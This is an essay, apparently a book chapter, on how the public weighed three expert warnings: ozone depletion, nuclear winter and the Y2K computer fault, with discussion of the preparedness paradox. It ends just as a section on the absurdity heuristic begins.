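In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published measurements from Halley Bay, an Antarctic research station where British scientists had recorded ozone since the 1950s. The average for October, early spring there, had fallen from around 300 Dobson units to below 200 by 1984. More than a third of the ozone was disappearing every spring, when the latest official estimate was a loss of 2% to 4% in the distant future.

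A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values. NASA's scientists had set their software to flag readings under 180 units as probable errors, and they were still checking the flagged readings when the British paper appeared. Experts, too, were inclined to distrust numbers so unlike any they had seen.

Chemists had failed to predict the hole because their calculations covered only reactions between gases, but the crucial reactions happen on the surfaces of cloud particles. Most of the chlorine in the lower stratosphere is normally bound in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which do not destroy ozone. In the Antarctic winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps the air over the continent, and this air gets cold enough for thin clouds to form. The two compounds react with each other on the cloud particles and release chlorine gas. When the sun returns in spring, its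 light splits the gas into chlorine atoms, which begin to destroy ozone.

The cycle that Molina and Rowland had described could not account for all the ozone loss, because it needs free oxygen atoms, which are scarce at the altitude of the hole. Molina helped to identify another cycle that does not need them. Two ClO molecules join together, and sunlight breaks the pair apart, releasing both chlorine atoms. The net reaction is 2 O₃ → 3 O₂.

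Some scientists at first thought that changing winds or solar activity might explain the hole. In August and September 1987, research aircraft flew into it from southern Chile, and their instruments showed ozone dropping steeply just where chlorine monoxide (ClO) rose, which left little doubt that chlorine was the cause. Molina and Rowland had been right that chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone. But they had not foreseen where the worst loss would occur or how soon, and in this respect the warning that critics had called a fantasy was too mild.

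### The treaty and the recovery

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had finished analysing the data from those flights. The original treaty required industrialized countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century and gave developing countries more time. Because the hole was still unexplained, the negotiators relied mainly on predictions of long-term loss, which were based on a theory with strong support but some important gaps.

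DuPont had partly changed its position by then. In a 1986 position statement, it still saw "no immediate danger" at current emission levels but acknowledged that all the models predicted significant depletion if emissions grew to three to five times those levels. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was declining over the northern hemisphere as well, and DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, nearly thirteen years after promising to do so if the evidence was good enough.

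Later amendments turned the cuts into a complete phase-out. Every country has ratified the treaty, and its administrative office, the Ozone Secretariat, says the parties have eliminated 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

The ozone layer is recovering slowly. The UN's 2022 scientific assessment projected that it would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Scientists have prepared a new assessment, and the full report is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that space debris and leaks of chemicals used to make other products might delay the recovery by up to a decade.

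The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to progress. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributes the difference mostly to weather, specifically an unusually powerful polar vortex, and estimates that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

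In 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues estimated what the treaty had prevented by simulating a world without it, in which CFC use kept growing by 3% a year. In their model, 17% of the world's ozone was gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The 2065 figure is probably higher than the real loss would have been, since people would surely have cut back once the damage became severe. Even so, the simulation helps correct the preparedness paradox, in which a successful precaution makes the original warning look mistaken.

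### Did the word "hole" persuade people?

Most laypeople find atmospheric chemistry obscure, yet they responded much more strongly to ozone depletion than to climate change. In *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture*, the sociologist Sheldon Ungar (2000) argued that people rarely have a reason to learn difficult science, but that they grasped the ozone threat because it fitted "bridging metaphors", images they already knew from popular culture. Anyone who had watched a spaceship in a film lose its protective shield could picture deadly rays coming through a hole in the ozone layer. The danger also felt immediate and connected with everyday life. Climate change had no comparable image, and a slightly warmer world did not sound like an emergency.

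The timing of the boycott counts against part of this argument. Americans gave up their spray cans in the mid-1970s, but nobody spoke of an ozone hole until 1985, so the word "hole" cannot have caused the change. "Shield" is a more plausible cause because journalists were already using it in the 1970s. The link with everyday life was also there from the start, since the spray can was an everyday object.

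Ungar's account better fits the second wave of concern. In Britain, where the warnings of the 1970s had not produced a boycott on the American scale, environmental campaigners persuaded the major manufacturers to give up CFC sprays in the late 1980s. By then people had both the image of the ozone hole and much stronger evidence that the danger was real, so it is difficult to say how much the image added.

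The comparison with climate change has a similar problem. Replacing a spray can takes almost no effort, whereas replacing fossil fuels means changing how people heat their homes, travel and make nearly everything they buy. The public might have responded very differently to the two warnings even if both had used equally good metaphors.

A vivid image can also spread without the science behind it. In *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?*, Meira Cartea (2016) reports that eight out of ten Spaniards believed the ozone hole was the key physical cause of climate change. The main cause is gases such as carbon dioxide, which trap heat that would otherwise escape into space. The mistake is easy to understand, since a hole in a shield seems likely to let in more sunlight and heat the planet.

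## Nuclear winter: a warning whose size is still disputed

In late 1983 a group of American scientists warned that a nuclear war could starve people in countries that no bomb had hit. They argued that smoke from burning cities would spread around the world and block so much sunlight that crops would freeze in summer. Like the ozone warning, this one rested on calculations about the upper atmosphere. Within eleven years of the ozone warning, measurements over Antarctica showed that the ozone layer was in danger, but nobody can test nuclear winter directly without fighting a nuclear war. Since there has been no nuclear war, the absence of a nuclear winter is not evidence against the warning.

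### From burning cities to failed harvests

The idea came partly from research on ozone. According to a history by the American Institute of Physics, Paul Crutzen, a Dutch chemist who later shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, began studying the effects of nuclear war in 1981, soon after collecting smoke from burning forests in Brazil. Earlier studies had looked at radioactive fallout, dust and damage to the ozone layer. Crutzen and the American chemist John Birks realized that fires started by a nuclear war would also produce vast amounts of smoke.

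Before a nuclear war can cause famine on the far side of the world, fires have to start and spread. The flash of a nuclear explosion ignites buildings, and the blast starts more fires in the wreckage. These fires may merge into a firestorm, a single great fire that sucks in air from all sides and sends smoke up in a tall column. Hiroshima had a firestorm in 1945, but Nagasaki did not (Starr, 2026, *2 Words in an Overlooked Flight Log Reveal a Chilling Detail*).

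The fires must then produce a great deal of black soot, and the soot must rise high enough to last. In the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, rain and snow remove soot within days or weeks. The stratosphere above it has no rain, so soot can stay there for years. Sunlight also heats the black particles, which warm the surrounding air and rise with it. Scientists call this self-lofting.

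Soot at that height would block sunlight over much of the world. Land would cool quickly and the oceans more slowly, and less rain would fall. Crops would get less light, warmth and water, and the growing season would be shorter. If countries with poor harvests stopped exporting food, people who depended on imports would go hungry too.

Scientists understand some of these links much better than others. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, reports that studies largely agree that the world would cool substantially if enough soot reached the upper atmosphere, but conflict on whether that much would get there. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, found the greatest uncertainty in the fires and smoke that start the chain and in how ecosystems and societies would respond at its end. Because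 famine would follow only if every link occurred, the uncertainty about each one adds to the uncertainty about famine.

### The 1983 study and "nuclear autumn"

*Nuclear winter* (Turco, Toon, Ackerman and colleagues, 1983) gave the first detailed estimate of the cooling. Scientists call the paper TTAPS, after the initials of its five authors, including the astronomer Carl Sagan. The researchers adapted models of volcanic eruptions to simulate wars of different sizes. Their main scenario was a war of 5,000 megatons, equivalent to 5 billion tonnes of TNT. In many of the simulated wars of several thousand megatons, sunlight fell to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures dropped to between −15 and −25 °C, from a normal average of about 13 °C.

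Turco and colleagues also simulated an attack of only 100 megatons, all of it on city centres, and land temperatures still fell below freezing. City centres contain so much flammable material that the fires mattered more than the total explosive power. This made the warning far more alarming, because 100 megatons was about 1% of the superpowers' arsenals.

The model was crude. It simulated a single column of air over land and left out winds, seasons and the heat stored in the oceans. The paper described the results as "necessarily imprecise".

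Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, used a three-dimensional model that included winds, seasons, oceans that warmed the land, and rain that removed some of the smoke. In their simulation, a summer war cooled the northern continents by very roughly 10 to 15 °C, less than half the drop in TTAPS. In *Nuclear winter reappraised*, an essay in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*, Thompson and Schneider (1986) concluded that a global apocalypse had become very improbable. People began to speak of a "nuclear autumn" instead.

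Autumn weather in July would still ruin many harvests, however reassuring the phrase sounds. Rice can fail after a few cold nights at the wrong time. In 1985, an international study by 300 scientists had concluded that the indirect effects of a large war, particularly hunger, might kill more people than the explosions. In *Nuclear Winter*, a letter to the magazine The Scientist, Malone argued that this study had resolved the scientific issue. That claim was too strong, because much of the chain of effects was still guesswork. Still, the new estimate had changed the likely temperature more than the likely consequences.

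### Carl Sagan as messenger

The television series *Cosmos* had made Sagan one of the best-known scientists in the world. On 30 October 1983 he described nuclear winter in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers across the United States, and a public conference in Washington opened the next day. The TTAPS paper did not appear in *Science* until 23 December. Some scientists had seen drafts since the spring, but most people who wanted to check the calculations had to wait nearly eight weeks after the *Parade* article.

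The organizers also worked hard for attention. *Nuclear Winter* (1985), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, quotes a publicist who thought the American invasion of Grenada had helped. The military had restricted coverage, so reporters came home from the island with little to write about, and nuclear winter gave them a subject.

Sagan immediately drew political conclusions from the science. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay, he proposed cutting the world's strategic arsenals to a small percentage of their size, below the level that could cause a climatic catastrophe (Sagan, 1983). He also wrote there that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than claims about less serious matters.

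Critics turned that sentence against him. Russell Seitz, a writer affiliated with Harvard, quoted it at the top of an attack in the Wall Street Journal. *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'* (Seitz, 1986) declared the theory dead and grouped it with the "Energy Crisis" and the "Population Bomb". It was fair to hold Sagan to his own standard. But comparing nuclear winter with other discredited alarms relied on the "we have heard this before" shortcut, since failed predictions about population are not evidence about how high soot rises.

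Other critics objected to the publicity more than to the idea. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a hostile blog post, quotes George Rathjens of MIT, who called nuclear winter the "worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public" he could remember. Rathjens supported arms control, so his complaint is hard to attribute to politics.

The politics of other critics were easier to see. Edward Teller, a nuclear physicist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, called Sagan a "propagandizer". As Ross notes, Teller argued that nobody knew enough to say whether a nuclear war would cool the climate, though he did not deny that it might. His laboratory designed nuclear weapons and stood to lose if the public decided that using them was suicidal. Martin (1988) concluded in *Nuclear winter* that political interests seemed to have influenced both the assumptions in the studies and the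 criticisms of them.

A layperson who judged the claims by the credibility of who made them would therefore have learned little, because anyone who discounted Sagan's claims over his support for disarmament had to discount Teller's for a similar reason. They would have learned more by noticing that Thompson and Schneider, who shared much of Sagan's concern about nuclear war, had published a lower estimate.

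### The Kuwait oil fires

In early 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraqi forces set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. Sagan forecast that the smoke might cause a regional version of nuclear winter and disrupt the Asian monsoon, the summer rains that more than a billion people depended on for food.

The monsoon came despite Sagan's forecast. According to Andreev's (2026) article for the Russian news agency RIA Novosti, *Опасения подтверждаются* ("Fears are confirmed"), the smoke absorbed 75% to 80% of the sunlight, but only in the region around the fires. It stayed below about 6,100 metres, well short of the stratosphere, and clouds soon washed it out. Sagan later included the forecast in a published list of his mistakes.

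The failure counts against Sagan's record as a forecaster, one of the things Goldman suggests laypeople check. It is weaker evidence against nuclear winter, because the wells were hundreds of separate fires spread across a desert, whereas a firestorm concentrates its heat in one enormous column. The Kuwait fires did test one part of the theory, self-lofting. Sagan had expected the sun to lift the smoke into the stratosphere, and it did not.

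Smoke from forest fires in western Canada did rise that way in 2017, from a higher starting point. National Geographic reported that the fires produced a storm cloud that carried smoke up to about 13 kilometres, and that the smoke climbed to about 23 kilometres over the next two months. Some of it stayed in the stratosphere for most of a year. Eos, an earth science magazine, reported that these observations supported the way nuclear winter models treat self-lofting. The two cases suggest that the sun can lift smoke that is already very high but may not lift lower smoke before rain removes it. The dispute then depends on how high a burning city would send its soot.

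### Small wars and famine

Interest in nuclear winter faded when the Cold War ended and the superpowers cut their arsenals. It revived in 2007, when Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and his colleagues studied it with modern climate models. They first simulated a war between India and Pakistan in which each side dropped 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs. They assumed this would put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, and in their model the world cooled by an average of about 1.25 °C. For a war between the United States and Russia, they assumed 150 million tonnes of soot, and the simulated world cooled by 7 to 8 °C, more than it had during the last ice age.

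The blog post that quotes Rathjens misleadingly contrasts Robock's "single-digit" cooling with the −25 °C of the original theory, as if the danger had almost vanished. The TTAPS figure is a temperature on land, while Robock's averages are drops in temperature over the whole planet, most of which is ocean. In the larger of the two wars, parts of North America cooled by more than 20 °C and much of Eurasia by more than 30 °C. In modern models, the soot also stays aloft for years, which TTAPS did not predict.

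Later studies estimated how the cooling would affect the food supply. *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026) describes one which estimated that, with 5 million tonnes of soot, the world would lose about 12% of its maize, wheat, rice and soybeans in the first year. In 2022 Lili Xia, her Rutgers colleague Robock and others combined models of climate, crops, fish and livestock. They estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan with larger bombs, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

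These totals depend on assumptions about behaviour as well as climate. Robock and colleagues published a version of the calculation in 2026 that gives about 6 billion deaths in the worst case. It assumes that international trade stops completely and that each country gives full rations to as many people as its food can support and nothing to everyone else. People would probably share food differently, plant hardier crops or keep some trade going, which could save lives. But the calculation also leaves out the loss of fertilizer, fuel, transport and public order, which could kill many more people. Most importantly, both the 2022 and 2026 estimates start with the soot already in the stratosphere, so they can't show whether it would get there.

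### How high would the soot rise?

In 2018 a team at Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory, simulated the fires as well as the climate. It assumed the same 100 bombs on India and Pakistan but found that most of the soot stayed too low to last and that the world hardly cooled. Robock's group objected that the team had modelled an area with too little to burn. The Los Alamos team tried again with much denser fuel and still found that little soot rose high enough to last.

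A team at Livermore reached a different result in 2020. In its simulations, the outcome depended heavily on how much fuel the cities contained, and with enough fuel, the soot rose and the climate cooled. Robock and colleagues now cite this study as support for their own findings. Ross, writing in a magazine that promotes arms control, describes the dispute as one between independent scientists and weapons laboratories with an interest in playing down the danger. That pattern is real, but the Livermore result is an important exception, and a layperson who judged each study by the institution that produced it would have misjudged this one.

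Fuel is difficult to estimate. *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (2020) cites evidence from wartime bombing that firestorms can develop where there is more than about 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre. But an earlier simulation of the 1943 Hamburg firestorm used only about 26. Modern buildings contain more concrete and more plastic than those of the 1940s, and nobody is sure how well they burn once a blast has reduced them to rubble.

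Moisture also affects how high smoke rises. When water vapour in a plume condenses into cloud, it releases heat that pushes the plume higher, as in a thunderstorm. Tarshish and Romps (2022), in *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere*, found that plumes can reach the stratosphere only if they are moist. The Los Alamos simulations used dry air, which may explain much of the disagreement.

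Researchers have looked for evidence in real fires. In 1986 American scientists burned 600 acres of forest near Los Angeles and flew aircraft through the smoke to measure how much light it blocked, according to a newspaper column of the time, republished by Science Musings (1986). Robock and Zambri (2018), in *Did Smoke From City Fires in World War II Cause Global Cooling?*, studied the 1945 bombing of 69 Japanese cities, which burned 461 square kilometres. The weather records were consistent with a slight cooling but too uncertain to show that the smoke had caused it.

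The best evidence from a nuclear attack is a note in a flight log. The navigator of the *Enola Gay*, the aircraft that bombed Hiroshima, wrote "CLOUD GONE" 97 minutes after the explosion, when he was about 750 kilometres away. According to Starr, a team led by David Romps used this note to estimate how high the smoke rose. A military memorandum recorded that haze, not the curve of the Earth, had hidden the cloud, so its top must still have been above the horizon, which at that distance meant the cloud was very tall. After allowing for the way air bends light, the team calculated with 95% confidence that the smoke had reached at least 11.3 kilometres.

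This makes it harder to argue that soot from a burning city always stays low. It does not show how much soot there was, or that any of it reached the stratosphere, which usually begins higher than that over Japan in August. Hiroshima was also a city of wooden houses, and one fire is weak evidence about the average of a hundred fires.

### A warning few people remember

Nuclear winter made front pages around the world before "fading from public view", in the words of The Scientist's 1989 article *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*. The newer studies have not brought it back. In January 2023 Paul Ingram, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, surveyed 3,000 people in Britain and the United States. Only about 3% of the British and 7.5% of the Americans said they had heard about nuclear winter from current media or culture. Slightly more, about 5% and 9%, remembered it from the 1980s.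 These answers show only where people recalled learning about the idea, so more may have recognized the phrase.

Ingram also gave half the participants a short summary of the research before asking how their governments should respond to a Russian nuclear attack on Ukraine. Those who saw it were less willing to support nuclear retaliation. Knowing about the warning therefore seems to affect what people would accept in a crisis, whether or not the summary described the scientific dispute fairly.

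Politicians may have taken more notice than the public. Robock, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far*, argue that the theory helped end the nuclear arms race. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev said the research had influenced him. But he also had other strong reasons to cut weapons, including a failing economy, so it is hard to know how much difference the warning made.

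### What would settle it

It is still unclear whether the 1983 warning was right. Later work has supported the claim that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would damage harvests around the world. But nobody yet knows whether a war would put that much soot there, so the effects could range from a mild disturbance to a famine that killed most of humanity.

The National Academies report did not choose between the rival camps or run its own simulations. Robock and colleagues cite it as confirmation that the remaining question is how bad the effects would be, while Ross says it found too much uncertainty to say how particular wars would affect the climate. Ross's description is closer to the report's summary, which repeatedly lists gaps in the models. The summary also notes that many older studies assumed wars with tens of thousands of warheads, more than the world now has, and that countries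 would probably use only about half their weapons.

It mainly recommended that separate groups run their models on the same fires and compare the results. If the Los Alamos and Rutgers teams both included moisture and used the same fuel, any remaining disagreement would be much easier to trace. A joint result would also be more persuasive to outsiders, who would no longer have to guess which laboratory's politics had affected its answer.

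The models also need better measurements. Brian Toon, one of the original TTAPS scientists, listed several in Stanford University's CISAC *Drell Lecture 2026* (2026). Satellites can now measure the size and type of buildings, which would improve estimates of fuel. Nobody has properly measured the smoke from burning buildings, and aircraft could collect more data on how wildfire smoke rises. The case for nuclear winter would become much stronger if modern cities turned out to hold plenty of fuel and produce black, long-lasting smoke, and much weaker if they held too little fuel for firestorms or if rain easily removed their smoke.

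No American federal agency has set up a programme to do this work, according to the announcement. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Nuclear winter*, 2026), and its findings may narrow the range. But no measurement can establish how many cities would burn in a war, because that depends on what frightened people decide once it has started.

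## The year 2000 computer problem: a disaster that did not come

The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, had a fixed date, unlike a nuclear war. Engineers warned that many computers would fail on or around 1 January 2000 because their programs stored years as two digits. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little broke when the date arrived. People still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or there was never going to be one.

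### The date fault

In the 1960s computer storage was expensive, so programmers saved space by leaving the "19" out of dates. They expected someone to replace their programs long before the end of the century. Many were still running in the 1990s, and newer programs often used the same format so that they could exchange data with the old ones.

Two digits are enough as long as both dates fall in the same century. To find the age of a person born in 1965, a program subtracts 65 from the current year:

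In 1999: 99 − 65 = 34

In 2000: 00 − 65 = −65

Someone born in 1965 turned 35 in 2000, but a program that stored only the last two digits of each year would subtract 65 from 0 and get -65. One program might stop because it had no instructions for a negative age, while another might ignore the minus sign and treat the 35-year-old as a pensioner.

Sorting and comparing dates goes wrong in the same way. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Thomas (2017) describes an automated radio station in New Zealand that kept replaying the 11 pm news from New Year's Eve. It treated the old bulletin as the newest because 99 is greater than 00. Some faults appeared years before 2000. In 1992 Mary Bandar, an American aged 104, was invited to join a class for four-year-olds because her birth year was recorded as "88".

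Programmers could fix the fault by expanding the year in every date to four digits. A cheaper method, called windowing, kept two digits but had the program read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Either way, they first had to find every date calculation in programs that could be hundreds of thousands of lines long, often with no documentation. They also had to consider embedded systems, the small processors inside equipment such as lifts, pumps and medical devices. One oil company had more than 40,000 of these on its offshore platforms.

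### Two different warnings

Engineers warned that many systems would stop or give wrong answers unless someone repaired them. The popular warning was that society would collapse, with no electricity, empty shops and vanished bank accounts. People who expected this called it TEOTWAWKI, for "the end of the world as we know it".

The popular warning, unlike the engineers' warning, could come true only if the faults were in essential equipment, many of them struck at once, backups failed too, and each failure brought down other systems. The quiet New Year refuted the popular warning, but it didn't show that the engineers were wrong, because people had made the repairs by then.

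Laypeople could check more of this argument than of the chemistry of ozone, since anyone can subtract 65 from 00. But they could not work out from the subtraction how many power stations depended on the answer, and for a long time the experts did not know either. In February 1999, after ten hearings, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem (1999) wrote that it could not predict what would happen because "The data simply does not exist."

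Embedded systems were the main reason to fear for power and water, but the popular warning lost most of its technical support before 2000 began. According to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the same committee's final report, forecasters in late 1998 and early 1999 expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, analysts reviewing test results had cut the forecast to 0.001%.

### What Americans expected and did

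In June 1998, 48% of Americans thought the year 2000 bug would cause major problems, according to Gallup's *Most Americans Calm And Collected In Face Of Possible Year 2000 Computer Chaos* (1998). That poll offered only "major" or "minor" as answers. Later polls, which Gallup (1999) collected just before the new year, also let people answer "no problems at all".

| Date of poll | Had heard "a great deal" about Y2K | Expected major problems | Would stockpile food and water |
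|---|---|---|---|
| December 1998 | 39% | 34% | 26% |
| March 1999 | 56% | 21% | 39% |
| August 1999 | 64% | 11% | 36% |
| November 1999 | 70% | 12% | 40% |
| December 1999 | 67% | 7% | 42% |

People became calmer as they heard more, most likely because much of what they heard was about repairs. In Gallup polls, the share of people confident that the federal government would upgrade its computers in time rose from 68% in December 1998 to 81% in August 1999. The share confident that large businesses would do so rose from 82% to 91%. In November 1999, the Clinton administration announced that it had repaired 99% of the government's most important systems (Dorobek, 1999, *Government nearly ready for 2000, administration says*).

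Many Americans seem to have understood that the warning applied only if the computers were not repaired, and to have worried less as they came to believe that engineers were doing the work. Boredom with the story is a less likely explanation, because it would not explain why they worried more about other countries. On 28 December 1999, 70% still thought major problems were likely abroad, where they had much less confidence in the repairs, and only 37% thought so of the United States (Gallup's *Public Skepticism About Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate*). In the same poll, 59% called the warnings a necessary precaution and 38% an overreaction.

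The 37% also suggests that people were less certain than the 7% in the table implies, because someone who would not predict major problems might still consider them "somewhat likely".

That remaining doubt may explain why plans to stockpile increased as fear declined. Tinned food and water were a cheap precaution, as roll-on deodorants had been in the 1970s, and people could use them later. In a Chicago poll, many who expected no computer trouble also wanted supplies in case their neighbours emptied the supermarkets (Los Angeles Times' *Poll Finds Chicago Residents Anxious About Y2K Woes* (1999)). But the stockpiling figures probably overstate what people did, because Gallup's interviewers suggested the idea. When they asked an open question instead, only 20% mentioned buying food and about half planned to do nothing.

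### What the repairs cost and what still failed

Nobody kept proper accounts of the spending. The US Commerce Department estimated that American government and business spent about $100 billion. International Data Corporation (IDC), a market research company, put the American total at $134 billion and the world total at $320 billion. A *Newsweek* journalist estimated the world total at $500 billion. Some of this money bought new computers and software that organizations would have needed within a few years anyway.

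Most of the failures were small. A video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 for returning a film 100 years late. Three dialysis machines stopped in Egyptian hospitals, and staff quickly got them working again. The Pentagon could not process intelligence from some satellites for two and a half hours, but the cause was a faulty repair.

The worst known case was at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield, England, whose laboratory screened pregnant women for the risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The risk rises with the mother's age, and from 4 January 2000 the laboratory's software calculated ages wrongly. As a result, about 150 women, most of them over 35, were told that their risk was low when it was high. One woman's risk was reported as 1 in 1,320 and later corrected to 1 in 80 (Liability Risk and Insurance's *Down's syndrome risks*).

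The error lasted until 24 May. Staff had noticed odd results but attributed them to a different mix of women, according to The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*. Four of the women gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome, and two others decided late in pregnancy to have abortions. The inquiry blamed overconfidence, because the screening service had worked well until then. The newspaper credits a routine audit with finding the error, while Thomas credits a health visitor who noticed an unusual number of births.

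### The preparedness paradox

Rankin (2000) complained in *Rankin On Thursday* that, within a week of the new year, some people were calling the whole scare a conspiracy by computer consultants. Their view, or a milder form of it, prevailed. When YouGov asked Americans aged 30 and over about the problem in January 2024, 68% called it an exaggerated problem that wasted time and resources, and only 14% called it a serious problem that people had managed effectively.

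This may be another case of the preparedness paradox, in which people take precautions because of a warning, the precautions prevent the harm, and people then treat the absence of harm as evidence that the warning was false. That inference is mistaken because the warning was about what would happen if nobody acted.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the mistake. Suppose that repairs had a 95% chance of preventing the disaster if the danger was real. A quiet New Year was then 95% likely if the warning was true and certain if it was false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.95. Someone who had given the warning a 50% chance of being true should lower that only to about 49%. Now suppose that a country made no repairs and had only a 10% chance of a quiet New Year if the warning was true. The ratio is then 0.1, and the same person should lower the probability to about 9%. These percentages are illustrative,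 but they show why a calm night is much stronger evidence against the warning in a country that did nothing than in one that prepared.

The paradox does not show that a warning was true. Arthur (2000), in *The last word on Y2K*, mocks the whole argument with a story about a medieval town that hires "rat preventers" before the year 1000. No rats appear, and the town's leaders complain about the expense. The preventers could claim success whether or not any rats had been coming, and so could the officials in charge of Y2K. Distinguishing an averted disaster from a false alarm requires evidence beyond the fact that no disaster happened.

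### Places that did little

*The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004) argues that most of the money spent on the repair programme was wasted. The economist John Quiggin was not relying on hindsight, since he had criticized the programme in Australian newspaper columns before 2000. His best evidence is a rough comparison with countries and firms that prepared less. Italy's official Y2K committee did not meet until February 1999, and the country concentrated on its critical systems. Much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing, and many small American firms had not prepared either. None of them suffered serious disruption, although a British business group had advised travellers to stay out of Italy for five weeks.

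This is the right kind of evidence, but the groups had made some repairs. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which had United Nations backing and World Bank money, compared spending per telephone line in 50 countries, using lines as a rough measure of how many automated systems each country had. Italy spent about $97 per line in 1999 and the United States about $195. The true gap was wider, because American organizations had started years earlier. IDC's estimate of total American spending works out at about $780 per line, perhaps eight times the Italian figure, but Italy still made a substantial effort.

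Bulgaria, at $2 per line, is closer to a country that did nothing. The usual objection is that poorer countries depended less on computers. Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's Y2K commission, raised it against IDC's conclusion that exaggeration wasted $70 billion worldwide (Barton). Quiggin replies that countries with old machines should have had more faults. That may be true, but a fault does less damage where staff can still run the equipment by hand, and the Senate committee reported that many late starters ran theirs by hand. Others set their computers' clocks back, which only postponed the problem.

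Thomas, a software engineer who led the consulting firm Deloitte's international Y2K work, adds that late starters benefited from work others had already done. Suppliers had already corrected software they sold worldwide. In 1996 repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code, and experts expected the price to exceed $4 by 1998, but it fell to a few cents because programmers developed tools that found and fixed the dates automatically. Early starters had also learned which kinds of equipment were safe to ignore.

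Quiggin asks why Australia should not have waited too, if waiting cost so little. His question is hard to answer for minor systems in 1999. But somebody had to go first, and in 1996 people had good reason to think waiting would cost more.

### Faults found in testing

Engineers could test a computer by setting its clock forward, which gave them evidence that did not depend on what happened at the real New Year. When Chrysler did this at a car plant in 1997, the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. In a 1998 test at a Swedish nuclear plant, the computers shut down the reactor. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the Rapier anti-aircraft missile would have failed to fire.

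Thomas lists many such cases, which leave little doubt that the engineers' warning was true but give much less support to the popular warning. A reactor that shuts down when its computer malfunctions has failed safely, and Quiggin points out that engineers generally design dangerous equipment to fail this way.

Tests at the food company Kraft suggest how rare the faults were and why people looked for them. Kraft checked 832 industrial controllers. About 83 used dates, and 4% of those, or roughly three, had a fault. But if a controller had failed, Kraft would have had to stop the production line, because it could not sell food that might be undercooked. Kraft also could not know in advance which three were faulty.

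### Near misses and silent errors

Two aluminium plants that ran the same software provided the nearest thing to a controlled experiment. The software could not count to the 366th day of a leap year, a fault related to the two-digit year problem but distinct from it. On 31 December 1996 it shut down the first plant without warning and damaged equipment. Staff there alerted the second plant, in Tasmania, whose operators overrode the computer by hand and avoided millions of dollars in losses. This case counts against Quiggin's argument that date faults in earlier leap years must have been trivial because nobody reported them.

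Quiggin's stronger argument was that no critical system would fail in 2000, even without further repairs, because none had failed in 1999. Many organizations began their financial year 2000 during 1999, so their accounting programs had to handle the new date early. The consultancy Gartner estimated that 35% of all Y2K failures would occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many still to come. Quiggin's inference is reasonable for accounting, where most of the early tests took place, but weaker for other systems.

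Quiggin's alternative was "fix on failure", which meant repairing a few critical systems in advance and the rest only when they broke. Many firms did this successfully. In surveys before the new year, over 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K faults, and the public had noticed almost none of them. The method works when a failure is obvious, such as a bill for a hundred years of film rental. But in Sheffield the computer kept producing plausible results, and the hospital took more than four months to discover the fault.

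Companies also kept some failures secret because they gained nothing by reporting them. According to the Senate committee, 32 countries reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had found many there. Many small faults could have stayed hidden this way, but a national power cut would have been very hard to hide.

The engineers were therefore right that many systems needed repair, and the people who expected society to collapse would almost certainly have been wrong even if the world had done much less repair work. It is harder to say how much money was wasted. IDC put the waste at $70 billion, a little over a fifth of its estimate of world spending, while Quiggin says most of the spending was wasted. He also explains why managers would have overspent in any case. They risked blame and lawsuits if they skipped repairs and something broke, but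 nobody would blame them for repairing too much.

The same incentives make the officials' later praise for the programme weak evidence that it was necessary. Quiggin complains that neither Australia nor the United States compared the programme's costs with its benefits. They could have done so by keeping copies of the old software, running them with the clock set to 2000, and recording what broke and how long it took someone to notice.

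## Rejecting a claim because it sounds absurd

Judging a claim by how strange it sounds is called the absurdity heuristic. People in the chemical industry did this when they dismissed ozone depletion as science fiction. By contrast, few people called the year 2000 computer fault absurd.

Most arguments about when this shortcut works come from essays by people who think the public dismisses the dangers of AI too quickly. These writers have a reason to want the shortcut discredited, so their claims need checking. Psychologists have tested some parts of the subject but not the most important ones.

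### When absurdity misleads

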